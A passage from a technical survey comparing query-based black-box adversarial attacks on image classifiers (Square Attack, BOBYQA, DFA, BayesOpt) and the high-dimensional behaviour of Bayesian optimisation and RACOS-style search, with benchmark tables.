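The budgets were 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. Nearly any search works for untargeted attacks, partly because a single image with random tiled noise often fools the network. The methods differ more on targeted attacks, where the (1+1) strategy succeeds much less often, while CMA-ES, which learns the most from earlier queries, succeeds in every case. This weakens the claim that learning is unnecessary, although Parsimonious also succeeds in every case, with only slightly more queries and without a statistical model.

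Meunier and colleagues reported no tests of Bayesian optimisation, although their software included it. They argue that its initial sampling stage takes a number of queries proportional to the number of variables, which would have exceeded their query budget. This is a good reason to avoid the method on a fine grid, but a weaker one on the 6 × 6 × 3 grid that Ru and colleagues tried, which has only 108 variables.

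*A Model-Based Derivative-Free Approach to Black-Box Adversarial Examples* (Ughi, Abrol and Tanner, 2020) adapts BOBYQA, a general algorithm that fits a simple formula to recent results and minimises it within a region where the fit should be reliable. The attack takes 50 variables at a time, starting with the areas of highest contrast. It queries the current image and 50 variants that each change one variable, fits a linear model, and uses about five more queries to move to the model's minimum. For large images, it starts with coarse blocks and refines them. A quadratic model performed no better and needed about twice as many initial queries.

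When BOBYQA uses a linear model, it is close to estimating a finite-difference gradient with large steps. It should therefore work best when the permitted change is small and the loss is nearly linear within that limit. On a small CIFAR-10 network with $\varepsilon=0.02$ and 3,000 queries, BOBYQA succeeded 1.15 times as often as Square Attack. On a version of the network defended by distillation, it succeeded 1.59 times as often.

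In their later comparison, Ughi and colleagues used the larger ResNet-50 and five targeted attacks. Some of the networks had undergone adversarial training, which includes adversarial inputs in the training data. The table shows the success rates of the three strongest methods.

| Network | Limit $\varepsilon$ | Queries | Square Attack | Parsimonious | BOBYQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.05 | 1,000 | 97% | 94% | 88% |
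| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.05 | 3,000 | 25% | 29% | 23% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 0.1 | 15,000 | 7% | 33% | 24% |

Square Attack's lead on undefended networks therefore does not carry over to defended ones. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, it stayed ahead even at $\varepsilon=0.005$, where its success rate was 20%, 1.5 times BOBYQA's. The linear model's advantage at small limits thus depends on the network. The advantage reappeared on ImageNet, where BOBYQA's final success rate at the smallest limit was 1.42 times Square Attack's.

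The comparison also included a Frank–Wolfe attack, which follows gradients estimated from finite differences. It came close to the best attacks only on CIFAR-10 with a very small limit. On the undefended ImageNet network with $\varepsilon=0.05$, Square Attack succeeded 1.66 times as often as the Frank–Wolfe attack.

When the attacks could change only the 1,000 highest-contrast pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, Square Attack had to use single-pixel squares. It did about as well as Parsimonious at large perturbation limits and worse at $\varepsilon=0.05$, while BOBYQA did best at the smaller limits. This fits the earlier evidence that much of Square Attack's strength comes from changing square blocks of pixels together.

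### Broad benchmarks

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) is the widest comparison. It implemented 29 query-based attacks from 2017 to 2023 in one codebase and ran them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. With score feedback, Square Attack was the best random search and SignHunter the best method based on gradient estimation. The best overall was MCG, which combines queries with a surrogate model. The surrogate is a classifier whose weights the tester has, and the tester uses its gradients to guide the search. PRGF, which also uses a surrogate, came close.

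With label-only feedback, CISA, which also used a surrogate, performed best overall, and RayS was the best random search. In untargeted attacks with a per-pixel limit, random search generally needed fewer queries than gradient estimation. It also worked better against defences. RayS and SFA, another random search, succeeded in more than 70% of targeted attacks against every defence tested, while OPT and Sign-OPT, two older label-only attacks, often failed on every image.

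These results support both parts of the third position but also limit it. The most successful attacks follow gradients from a surrogate model, so prior knowledge of similar networks helps more than a better blind search. A tester who can obtain a surrogate has less reason to use any of the methods compared here. Zheng and colleagues also found that newer architectures, such as ConvNeXt-T and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, generally took more queries to attack and were fooled less often than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. The low query counts from 2019 are therefore a poor guide to newer systems.

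More recent work, such as the 2026 defence by Javeri and colleagues and the 2026 study of zeroth-order Hessian approximation, still uses these as the standard methods to test against. Neither paper establishes a new ranking of them against Bayesian or classification-based search.

### Where the slope misleads

Where the loss is flat, as with tree ensembles, comparing the loss after small changes to the input doesn't show which way to move. Square Attack can cross a flat region because it moves pixels from one end of their permitted range to the other. But it accepts only improvements, so when every failing candidate has the same loss, each attempt changes just one square of the initial striped pattern. The (1+1) evolution strategy accepts ties as well as improvements, so it can drift across a flat region, but without guidance. Random search therefore works well when the loss has steps, but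 not when it gives no feedback at all.

The difference is larger when a defence hides the gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a digit classifier that used logit squeezing, a defence that discourages large outputs. A gradient-based search with access to the weights left 70.6% of the digits correctly classified after one run and 5.0% after 10,000 restarts. Bandits, which uses queries to estimate gradients by finite differences, left 37.3%. A single run of Square Attack with 20,000 queries left 2.6%. Finite differences approximate the same misleading local slope that backpropagation computes, whereas Square Attack compares losses at points far apart.

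Some limits on the perturbation also make gradients less useful. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) let an attack change only 50 of the 50,176 pixels in an ImageNet picture, but by any amount. Their random search repeatedly replaces some of the 50 chosen pixels with others in random extreme colours, and keeps the new set if the loss falls. It raised the error rate of a VGG network to 98.2%, while a search with estimated gradients reached 61.4%. Even a search with the true gradients reached only 87.0%, so the main difficulty was choosing which pixels to change.

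Gradient estimation also does poorly on very small budgets. With 100 queries, a search that uses 50 pairs of directions per step can take only one step, while random search can test 100 complete candidates. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared success rates over the first 200 queries and found that Square Attack did better than the Bayesian attack from Shukla and colleagues, who recommend Bayesian optimisation in that range. The two sets of results came from different samples of images, so small differences between them would mean little.

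### What a learning method must beat

For an undefended image classifier with score feedback, a classification-based or Bayesian method has to beat Square Attack at the same perturbation limit and query budget. Untargeted attacks leave little room for improvement. A Bayesian search that starts by querying 20 random points has already exceeded Square Attack's median of 11 queries on ResNet-50. It could still save queries on harder images, so the comparison should report success at each budget, not just the median.

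Targeted attacks and attacks on defended networks leave more room for improvement. Comparisons in these settings should also include CMA-ES, Parsimonious and BOBYQA, because Square Attack can be a weak baseline. For example, a 20% success rate after 15,000 queries on the adversarially trained ImageNet network would be nearly three times Square Attack's but well below Parsimonious's.

A fair test would give every method the same grid, starting stripes and permitted changes. Otherwise, a good result may come from the search space rather than the learning. This matters especially for RACOS, because its published settings make it close to random coordinate search. Its classifier is useful only if RACOS finds adversarial inputs in fewer queries than random changes to the same variables would. A Bayesian method also has to save enough queries to make up for the time it takes to fit its model.

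## How each method copes with many dimensions

Many researchers believe that Bayesian optimisation fails beyond about 20 variables. Frazier gives that figure in his tutorial, and Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Standard Gaussian Process Can Be Excellent for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* that the supposed limit is sometimes as low as 15. Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) cite tests in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* in which simple versions did worse than random search on problems with more than 10 variables. RACOS's inventors, by contrast, reported good results with 1,000 variables. The difference matters for image attacks because even a coarse pixel grid can have several hundred variables.

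### Distances in a large cube

A Gaussian process predicts a candidate's score mainly from nearby earlier candidates, and there are hardly any of these when the space has many variables. If every variable lies between 0 and 1 and the search draws two candidates at random, their squared difference in each variable averages 1/6, so with $d$ variables their squared distance averages $d/6$. The table shows how this affects a squared exponential kernel with unit variance.

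| | 10 variables | 1,000 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Typical distance between two random points | 1.29 | 12.9 |
| Standard deviation of that distance | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Distance from a new point to the nearest of 1,000 random points | about 0.5 | about 12 |
| Covariance at the typical distance, length scale 0.5 | 0.036 | $10^{-145}$ |
| Covariance if the length scale grows with $\sqrt d$ (0.5 and 5) | 0.036 | 0.036 |

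With 1,000 variables and a length scale of 0.5, all earlier candidates are almost equally far from a new one, and none provides information about its score. The model therefore predicts its prior mean nearly everywhere. The problem starts well below 1,000 variables. In *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) calculated how many queries are needed before this kernel differs visibly from one that treats all scores as independent. It took about 3,000 queries with 18 variables, and 5,000 were not enough with 24.

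Hvarfner and colleagues prove that expected improvement leads Bayesian optimisation to query near the best candidate so far. Researchers used to think that the search would waste its queries on the edges of the space, where uncertainty is highest. If the best score so far is one standard deviation above the prior mean, the next query has a correlation of at least 0.54 with the best candidate. At a length scale of 0.5, that is a distance of at most 0.55, in a cube where random points are 12.9 apart.

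Bayesian optimisation chooses its next query by maximising the acquisition function, usually by following its gradient from randomly chosen starting points. Far from the data, this function is flat. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, found that the program then stays where it started, so it queries a random point and the method becomes random search. If the program also starts from slightly altered copies of its best candidates, the method becomes local search instead.

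A longer length scale would restore the correlations, but the usual fitting procedure may never reach one. It follows the gradient of the marginal likelihood, which also shrinks as distances grow, until the computer rounds it to zero. Xu and colleagues calculate that, with a starting length scale of 0.5, a random pair of points has a 99% probability of contributing no usable gradient once there are 205 variables. The Matérn-5/2 kernel, whose covariance falls more slowly with distance, reaches that probability at 1,040 variables. In their tests with 500 random points and the default starting value of two popular software libraries (0.69), training failed from 200 variables upwards with the squared exponential kernel and from 600 with the Matérn. The Bayesian attacks by Shukla and colleagues and by Ru and colleagues use Matérn kernels, so they are less exposed to this failure.

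### RACOS against random embeddings

RACOS has no length scale to fit. It cuts the space along one coordinate at a time, and the distance between two values of a coordinate, such as 0.3 and 0.8, is the same with 1,000 variables as with 10.

Yu and colleagues tested how well RACOS could minimise two standard functions with 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 variables, allowing 30 evaluations per variable. The Sphere function, $\sum_i (x_i-0.2)^2$, is a smooth bowl, while Ackley is a bowl with ripples produced by a cosine term. They compared RACOS with CMA-ES, simultaneous optimistic optimisation (which repeatedly divides the most promising parts of the space) and REMBO, a form of Bayesian optimisation that uses random embeddings. On both functions, RACOS's final value rose most slowly as the number of variables grew. In another test, with 500 variables, its value also fell fastest, over budgets of up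 to 200,000 evaluations on Sphere and 50,000 on Ackley.

REMBO was the only Bayesian method in the comparison, and it was a poor match for these functions. It draws a random matrix $A$ with a row for each original variable and only a few columns, searches over a short list of numbers $z$, and queries the candidate $x=Az$. If only two of 1,000 variables affect the score, a random plane through the space almost certainly contains a point with the right values for both, as long as the plane extends far enough. *Bayesian Optimization in a Billion Dimensions via Random Embeddings* (Wang, Hutter and colleagues, 2013) reports success with billions of variables when few dimensions matter.

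On Sphere, every variable matters equally. With 1,000 variables, the centre of the cube has a value of $1{,}000\times0.3^2=90$. Moving from the centre to the best point in a random ten-dimensional slice through it removes on average only 10/1,000 of the squared distance to the minimum, so the value there is still about 89. REMBO could not have done well here even with a perfect model of the slice.

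RACOS may not have come close to the minimum either. Since each batch of 100 queries normally changes only one coordinate of the best point, 30,000 evaluations would have changed at most 299 of the 1,000 variables. Sphere also suits this kind of search unusually well, because moving one variable closer to 0.2 always helps, whatever the values of the others. Ackley suits it nearly as well, and its cosine completes only one cycle between 0 and 1, so there are few local minima where the search could get stuck.

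Two less artificial tests give better evidence for RACOS. Yu and colleagues trained classifiers with a non-convex loss on datasets with 123 and 256 features. In this problem, the best value of one weight depends on the others. With 40 evaluations per variable, RACOS reached a lower loss than REMBO, CMA-ES and optimistic optimisation at every setting. On five clustering problems with 208 to 1,000 binary variables, it was significantly better each time than randomised local search, which makes small random changes and keeps the improvements. This is some evidence that RACOS does more than random coordinate search, though it may have done better simply because it compares about 50 different changes before accepting one.

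### Shrinking the region: RACE-CARS

Han and colleagues ran a broader test of RACE-CARS, the version of SRACOS that occasionally shrinks the search region around the best point. They used four functions, first with 50 variables and 5,000 evaluations, then with 500 variables and 50,000 evaluations. Each variable ranged from −10 to 10, which gives Ackley many more ripples than in the 2016 test. They compared RACE-CARS with SRACOS, CMA-ES, differential evolution (which builds new candidates from the differences between old ones) and ZO-Adam (which follows estimated gradients), but not with Bayesian optimisation. The table gives the average final value over 30 runs with 500 variables, where the minimum is zero.

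| Function | RACE-CARS | SRACOS | ZO-Adam | Differential evolution | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley | 0.003 | 3.99 | 0.16 | 2.93 | 1.14 |
| Levy | 2.87 | 47.6 | 538 | 54.4 | 153 |
| Rastrigin | 590 | 1,861 | 4,358 | 3,174 | 2,121 |
| Sphere | 0.11 | 209 | 0.18 | 30.5 | 0.0 |

RACE-CARS did best on every function except Sphere, and the ranking at the top was the same with 50 variables. SRACOS came second on Levy and Rastrigin but last on Ackley and Sphere. CMA-ES reached the minimum of Sphere in 50,000 evaluations, which is hard to reconcile with the 2016 result, where RACOS beat it on the same function with the same number of variables. The reversal may be due to the different variable ranges or to Han and colleagues' tuning of their baselines, but the 2016 ranking of the two methods does not hold generally.

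RACE-CARS works the same way as SRACOS except that it shrinks the search region, so most of its improvement must come from the shrinking. With 500 variables, it shrank the side of the region by 5% about 50 times, leaving a box roughly 8% as wide as the original, so the classification-based method that does better in high dimension is the one that searches more locally.

Han and colleagues also tuned prompts for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Each prompt was a list of continuous numbers in place of words, and the methods tried to minimise the model's error on a text classification task. A prompt of 50 positions contains tens of thousands of numbers, so the researchers used a random matrix to generate it from 500 variables, much as REMBO does. Each method could call the model 8,000 times. RACE-CARS improved faster than SRACOS on all four datasets. CMA-ES was ahead of RACE-CARS on every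 dataset except SST-2, although the researchers saw signs that CMA-ES was overfitting. SST-2, a set of film reviews, was also the dataset on which they had adjusted RACE-CARS's settings.

### Embeddings, additive kernels and trust regions

Defenders of Bayesian optimisation had several ways to deal with distance before 2024, and most of them assume something about the objective.

Random embeddings assume that few directions matter, and they can also produce points $Az$ outside the permitted range. REMBO clips such points to the boundary, so many different values of $z$ can produce the same or nearly the same candidate. A later method, HESBO, keeps every candidate within the limits by making each original variable a copy of one of the few search variables, sometimes with its sign reversed. Another, ALEBO, keeps the random matrix but restricts the search to values of $z$ that need no clipping.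 The coarse pixel grids in image attacks are also embeddings, but the tester chooses the map using knowledge of images instead of drawing it at random.

For functions like Sphere, where no small set of variables is enough, the RACOS family can use sequential random embeddings. Yu and colleagues named random embeddings as a next step, and the ZOOpt toolbox offers the sequential version. The search optimises within one random slice, keeps the best point, draws a new random slice through it and repeats. Each slice can correct part of the error left by the earlier ones. For the 1,000-variable Sphere, a ten-dimensional slice removes about 1% of the remaining value, so 100 slices would reduce it from 90 to about 33. At 300 evaluations per slice, this would take 30,000 evaluations, the same as in the 2016 test. A value of 33 is much better than REMBO's 89, but still far from the minimum. The method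 works best when a few directions matter a lot and the rest only a little.

Additive kernels assume that the objective is a sum of functions, each of which depends on a small group of variables. Two candidates that are far apart overall may still be close in many groups, so they remain correlated. In the extreme case of one variable per group and a length scale of 0.5, two random candidates have an average covariance of 0.76 for any number of variables, compared with $10^{-145}$ for the ordinary kernel with 1,000 variables. The groups are hard to find. Xu and colleagues recount that groups learned from little data can be wrong and leave the search stuck, and that one later method did better by choosing them at random.

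TuRBO, which LA-MCTS runs inside its regions, assumes less. *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* (2019) introduced it to replace a single model of the whole space with local models, each confined to its own box. Two random points in a 1,000-dimensional box with sides of 0.1 are typically 1.29 apart, the same distance as in a 10-dimensional cube with sides of 1.

According to *Comparison of High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization Algorithms on BBOB* (2023), the side of TuRBO's box starts at 0.8 of the variables' range and doubles after three successes in a row, up to a maximum of 1.6. It halves after a run of failures, and once it falls below about 0.008, which takes seven halvings from the starting size, the search starts again elsewhere. RACE-CARS can only shrink its region, so it cannot recover if it shrinks around the wrong point. TuRBO can also run several boxes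 at once and give more queries to the most promising, but *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization over High-Dimensional Search Spaces* (2021) reports that methods of this type had not gained much from doing so.

Like RACOS, TuRBO also limits how far a candidate can move from a point that already works. It generates candidates by replacing each variable of the best point with probability $20/d$, so about 20 variables change, whereas RACOS with its published settings changes one. But TuRBO then uses its model to choose among many such candidates before it makes a query.

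### Longer length scales

In 2024, two groups showed that an ordinary Gaussian process could do without these devices. Hvarfner and colleagues put a log-normal prior on each length scale,

$$\ell_i \sim \mathrm{LogNormal}\!\left(\sqrt2+\tfrac12\log d,\ \sqrt3\right),$$

so that the most probable length scale is about $0.2\sqrt d$. That is 0.5 with 6 variables and 6.5 with 1,000. At this length scale, two random points have a covariance of about 0.14 in any number of dimensions. The data can still move individual length scales away from the starting assumption, for instance if a few variables turn out to matter most.

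They compared this version with seven other methods, including TuRBO, CMA-ES and one with additive kernels, on five problems with 124 to 6,392 variables. It did best by a wide margin on two, tuning 180 settings of a regression on DNA data and controlling the simulated humanoid with 6,392 weights. It ranked first or second on the other three. It also matched or beat TuRBO on four problems with 12 to 32 variables, so the change does not obviously hurt performance with fewer variables.

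Xu and colleagues reached a similar result without a special prior. On eleven problems with 30 to 388 variables, Bayesian optimisation with a plain Matérn kernel was consistently among the best methods. The squared exponential kernel did well up to 180 variables and badly above that. When they changed only the starting value of its length scales, from 0.69 to $\sqrt d$, it came close to the best results. Much of the evidence for a 20-variable limit may therefore reflect a default setting in the software.

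Papenmeier and colleagues simplified the method further by starting the length scales at $\sqrt d/10$ and maximising the likelihood alone. The table ranks five versions by final result. "Local starts" means the program also looks for its next query near the best candidates. Bounce is an embedding method that adds dimensions as it runs.

| Problem | Variables | $\sqrt d/10$, local starts | Scaled prior | $\sqrt d/10$ | Fixed start of 0.69 | Bounce |
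|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car design (Mopta08) | 124 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| DNA regression | 180 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Simulated ant | 888 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Simulated humanoid | 6,392 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | ran out of memory |

No way of setting long length scales is best on every problem. Starting from fixed values does well with 180 variables, but on the ant and humanoid tasks the length scales never moved from those values and the method behaved like random search.

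These successes do not mean that the model has learned the objective. Even a linear function of 6,392 variables has 6,393 unknown coefficients, but the humanoid tests typically allow only about 1,000 queries. Doumont and colleagues replaced the usual kernel with a linear one, which can represent only a slope. After they mapped the candidates onto a sphere, the linear kernel matched the best methods on problems with 60 to more than 6,000 variables. Without that mapping it did very badly, because a linear model always places the next query at the edge of the permitted range. This might matter less in image attacks, since successful perturbations usually lie at that edge.

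Papenmeier and colleagues also attribute good results at around 1,000 variables to local search rather than to a well-fitted model. Local search makes Bayesian optimisation more like the estimated-gradient methods, which also follow a rough slope from the current best point. However, Bayesian optimisation can combine all its past queries into one estimate.

*BO-Arena* (Doumont, Christie and colleagues, 2026), the newest comparison, suggests that Hvarfner and colleagues' version needs few additions. It reimplemented six leading methods and ran each 20 times on six problems with 60 to 6,392 variables, mostly for 1,000 queries. That version was the strongest overall, and adding TuRBO's boxes to it brought no improvement on the problems shown. Adding the local starts that Papenmeier and colleagues recommend didn't help either, perhaps because the version can already follow the gradient of its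 acquisition function.

### What remains of the 20-variable limit

The limit does not hold in general. Difficulty depends on how much the objective varies across the space, and the number of variables is only a rough guide to that. Papenmeier and colleagues give a two-variable example with a length scale of 0.025, where expected improvement failed to find the maximum within 100 queries even with the correct kernel. Long length scales help only when the objective has a broad trend.

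The benchmarks may also make Bayesian optimisation look better than it is. Papenmeier and colleagues found that only about 31 of the 124 variables in the car design problem, and 69 of the 180 in the DNA problem, needed careful setting. In the best solutions, the others were mostly at the edge of their range, and an optimiser using a model with long length scales soon sets them there. A third common problem has 388 variables, but three matter most. The simulated ant and humanoid are therefore better evidence.

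The evidence for RACOS and RACE-CARS has a similar weakness, because much of it comes from synthetic functions. In the BO-Arena tests, a different method won by a wide margin on each of three such functions. Papenmeier and colleagues found the same pattern with 100 variables, where TuRBO won on Levy, CMA-ES on Schwefel and the scaled prior on Griewank. A researcher could therefore make almost any of these methods look best by choosing the function.

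None of these studies compares the RACOS family with a Gaussian process whose length scales suit the dimension. SRACOS beat Bayesian optimisation at training controllers in 2017, seven years before the scaled prior was introduced. CMA-ES appears in both sets of tests, but their budgets differ too much to use it as a common baseline. RACOS and RACE-CARS had between 10 and 400 evaluations per variable on the synthetic functions, while the humanoid task allowed 1,000 queries, or about one for every six variables. With that budget, SRACOS could change at most 900 of the 6,392 weights after its initial 100 queries, whereas a Gaussian process can propose changes to all of them at once.

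The better choice for a smooth objective therefore probably depends on the number of queries per variable. An image attack with 200 queries and 588 variables has about one query for every three variables, which is close to the conditions in which Gaussian processes have done well. With 10,000 queries it has 17 per variable, which is within the range of the RACOS tests, and a Gaussian process fitted to every past query is slow to update. Bayesian optimisation can still be used with many queries, however. Doumont and colleagues kept it practical for about 20,000 by fitting the model to only the latest 100, and their version performed competitively with a more complicated approximation.

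## How many queries attacks on image classifiers need

Attacks on ImageNet classifiers often have less than one query per variable. Classification-based search and Bayesian optimisation each have one well-documented attack that works under these conditions. The first is DFA (derivative-free attack), which Bu and colleagues built on the RACOS code. The second is the BayesOpt attack by Ru and colleagues, which uses a Gaussian process. The attacks date from 2019 and 2020, so their query counts are not a guide to current systems.

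### How DFA searches

DFA changes pixel values by whole numbers. For an ImageNet picture, it searches a 100 × 100 × 3 grid of 30,000 variables, each between −10 and 10 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. Bilinear upsampling then enlarges the result to the full picture.

The loss is one minus the probability of the target class in a targeted attack, and one minus the probability of the second most probable class in an untargeted attack. In both cases, it drops to zero as soon as the attack succeeds.

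1. Draw five random perturbations and query them.
2. Label the two with the lowest loss good and the other three bad.
3. Pick one of the good perturbations and 10 variables at random.
4. For each of these variables, count the bad perturbations with a higher value than the good one and those with a lower value. If more are higher, reduce the upper limit of the range to a random number between the good value and the nearest higher bad value. Otherwise, raise the lower limit in the same way.
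5. Draw new values for the 10 variables from what remains of their ranges, and copy everything else from the good perturbation.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are three new perturbations. Query them, keep the best five of all eight, and return to step 2.

Suppose the good perturbation has the value 3 for one variable and the bad ones have −6, 5 and 8. Two of the three bad values are higher than 3, so the upper limit falls to a number between 3 and 5. If that number is 4, the new value comes from the range −10 to 4 instead of −10 to 10.

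These settings differ considerably from those published for RACOS. DFA learns from three bad points instead of 99, does not require its box to exclude them all, and changes 10 variables instead of one. It also updates its best point after every three queries instead of every 100, which brings it closer to SRACOS.

The classifier probably contributes little after the early rounds. By then the five surviving perturbations are likely to descend from one recent ancestor, so they differ in only a small share of the 30,000 variables. For most variables that step 3 picks, the bad perturbations then have the same value as the good one, which leaves no difference for step 4 to use. DFA would then behave much like an evolutionary search that changes 10 random variables and keeps the best results. Bu and colleagues did not compare DFA with an attack that makes the same random changes without a classifier,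 so their results don't show how much the classifier contributes.

### Successes that disappear with rounding

Bu and colleagues used whole-number brightness steps so that rounding would not undo successful attacks. Most attacks work on the network's real-valued inputs, but saving the picture rounds brightness to whole steps, so a change of 0.4 steps disappears. Attacks that look for the smallest possible perturbation are the most vulnerable, because they stop just across the boundary between two classes, where a small rounding error can return the picture to its correct class.

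Bu and colleagues analysed 35 published methods, of which 34 searched over real numbers and 29 did not account for rounding. They also ran 20 open-source tools with default settings, converted the results to valid images and counted the successes again. Fourteen tools had fewer successes after conversion. Eight lost more than half of their successes, and six lost more than 70%. The table gives some of the results for 100 ImageNet pictures.

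| Tool | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner (follows true gradients) | 100% | 10% |
| Bandits | 94% | 11% |
| ZOO | 58% | 6% |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 28% |
| Natural evolution strategies | 100% | 53% |
| GenAttack | 100% | 91% |
| BIM (follows true gradients in whole-number steps) | 100% | 100% |

The tools did not all attack the same network under the same limit, so the table can't be used to rank them. A test of BIM gives cleaner evidence of the cause. By default, Foolbox, a standard toolbox, follows BIM with a binary search for a smaller perturbation, and BIM lost 90% of its successes when this step was included.

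Changing the settings rarely helped. The single-step gradient attack FGSM could avoid the problem completely if its step was a whole number of brightness levels (76/255 instead of 0.3). Three other tools lost fewer successes after tuning, but they needed more queries or larger perturbations. The remaining ten did not improve, and four of them had no suitable setting to change.

A black-box tester can more easily solve this by rounding every candidate before querying it. Uploading an image file to a remote service has the same effect. This prevents false successes, although the search may waste queries on changes that rounding removes. Rounding is therefore a bigger problem when comparing published success rates than when running a new test.

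### DFA's results

The main test used 100 ImageNet pictures and the Inception v3 network, and each pixel value could change by at most 10 brightness steps. In targeted attacks, the target was the class the network ranked eleventh for the original picture. Runs were limited to 30,000 rounds (about 90,000 queries) and 30 minutes. The table gives success before and after rounding, followed by the average number of queries.

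| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DFA | 99% / 99%, 4,746 | 96% / 96%, 12,740 |
| GenAttack | 100% / 93%, 4,008 | 100% / 84%, 12,369 |
| Natural evolution strategies | 100% / 77%, 4,741 | 100% / 47%, 13,421 |
| AutoZOOM | 100% / 57%, 2,224 | 95% / 43%, 14,322 |
| Bandits | 100% / 12%, 4,595 | not available |
| ZOO | 89% / 5%, 85,368 | 69% / 5%, 203,683 |

A larger share of DFA's successes survived rounding, but it used about as many queries as most of its rivals, whose averages include successes that were lost in rounding. AutoZOOM's low untargeted average also comes from a looser limit, which applies to the total size of the perturbation instead of each pixel value. When Bu and colleagues reduced that limit from 20 to 12, AutoZOOM's average rose to 4,971 queries. DFA's perturbations averaged 8.33 in total size.

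Bu and colleagues' 2022 journal version keeps all these figures and adds that GenAttack is not fully black-box, because its code calls the target's own routine for converting pixel values into network inputs. These routines vary. One version of Inception v3 scales pixels to between −0.5 and 0.5 and another to between −1 and 1, so an outside tester would have to guess the range.

On 200 handwritten digits, DFA always succeeded, with an average of 817 queries for untargeted attacks and 1,593 for targeted ones. An attack based on finite differences needed 1,568 queries in both cases and succeeded on 94.5% of the digits when untargeted and 72% when targeted. DFA also fooled the winner of a 2017 defence competition on all 100 ImageNet pictures. That system combined four networks, each with a filter to remove adversarial noise, and the competition allowed changes of up to 32 brightness steps. Against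 an adversarially trained digit classifier, DFA succeeded on only 10.5% of the digits. In the comparison, the best gradient-based attack on the public leaderboard succeeded on exactly the same images.

These results show that DFA is reliable but inefficient. In its untargeted successes, the average squared change to a pixel value was $2.6\times10^{-4}$ on a scale from 0 to 1. DFA starts with uniformly random whole numbers between −10 and 10 on the coarse grid, which would give about $2.5\times10^{-4}$ after upsampling, so its perturbations remained about as small as the starting noise. Moving every pixel value to the limit would give $1.5\times10^{-3}$. An average untargeted success took about 1,580 rounds, each changing 10 variables, so the search had altered at most 15,800 of the 30,000 starting values. Square Attack, which starts at the limit, needed about a twenty-fourth as many queries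 on the same type of network, with a slightly looser limit of 0.05.

### The BayesOpt attack

Ru and colleagues tested three versions of their attack. The plain version fits one Gaussian process to the values on a fixed pixel grid. The second learns the grid size during the search, and the third uses an additive kernel. All three choose queries by the upper confidence bound, with a multiplier of 2, and refit the kernel every five queries.

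The version that learns its grid treats each size as a competing explanation of the scores seen so far. If $g$ is a grid size and $\mathcal D$ the past queries with their scores, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(g\mid\mathcal D)=\frac{p(\mathcal D\mid g)\,p(g)}{\sum_{g'}p(\mathcal D\mid g')\,p(g')}.$$

With no prior preference for any size, the most probable grid is the one with the highest marginal likelihood $p(\mathcal D\mid g)$. Suppose the log marginal likelihoods are −52 for an 8 × 8 grid, −47 for 14 × 14 and −49 for 18 × 18. The probabilities are then 0.6%, 88% and 12%. The program continues with the 14 × 14 grid and repeats the comparison after another 40 queries. Each marginal likelihood should be an average over all plausible kernel settings, but the program uses only the best-fitting settings, which could make it overconfident.

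The additive version learns its grouping of the variables in a similar way. Every 40 queries, it tries 20 random groupings and keeps the one with the highest marginal likelihood. On the 588-variable CIFAR-10 grid, it uses 12 groups of 49 variables.

All tests were targeted attacks on 50 pictures from each dataset. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the attack tried all nine wrong classes for each picture, with up to 1,000 queries per attempt. On ImageNet, it tried one random class per picture, with up to 2,000 queries. The limit was 0.3 for digits and 0.05 for the other datasets. Each cell gives the success rate and the median number of queries among successful attempts.

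| Attack | Digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesOpt, additive | 97%, 46 | 87%, 154 | 60%, 1,247 |
| BayesOpt, learned grid | 98%, 75 | 87%, 159 | 32%, 922 |
| BayesOpt, plain | 82%, 42 | 72%, 141 | 16%, 1,113 |
| GenAttack | 92%, 146 | 68%, 246 | 12%, 1,354 |
| AutoZOOM | 99%, 229 | 38%, 102 | 2%, 1,451 |

The plain version's low medians are misleading because it failed on many attempts that the other two versions solved. On ImageNet it fooled the network on 8 of the 50 pictures, about the same as GenAttack's 6, while the additive version succeeded on 30. It searched a 48 × 48 × 3 grid of 6,912 variables, so most of the gain on ImageNet must come from dividing the variables into groups rather than from Bayesian optimisation itself.

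Ru and colleagues then let the rivals continue until they matched the best BayesOpt success rate.

| Dataset and success rate | BayesOpt | GenAttack | AutoZOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 98% | 833 | 3,500 | 800 |
| CIFAR-10, 87% | about 890 | 5,141 | 3,880 |
| ImageNet, 60% | 1,985 | 4,711 | 19,451 |

In their summary, Ru and colleagues claim comparable success with two to five times fewer queries. The comparison with GenAttack fits that claim, but AutoZOOM needed just as few queries on digits, though the test helped it by letting it exceed the perturbation limit at individual pixels.

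The choice of grid can change how the attacks rank. In a smaller test on 27 CIFAR-10 images, the plain version succeeded in 52% of attempts on an 8 × 8 × 3 grid, behind AutoZOOM with 56% and GenAttack with 67%. On a 16 × 16 × 3 grid it reached 83%, while GenAttack reached 79% and AutoZOOM only 3%. The main CIFAR-10 comparison used a 14 × 14 × 3 grid for the fixed-grid methods. AutoZOOM's developers recommend that size, but AutoZOOM did better on the 8 × 8 × 3 grid.

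### Comparing the two families through GenAttack

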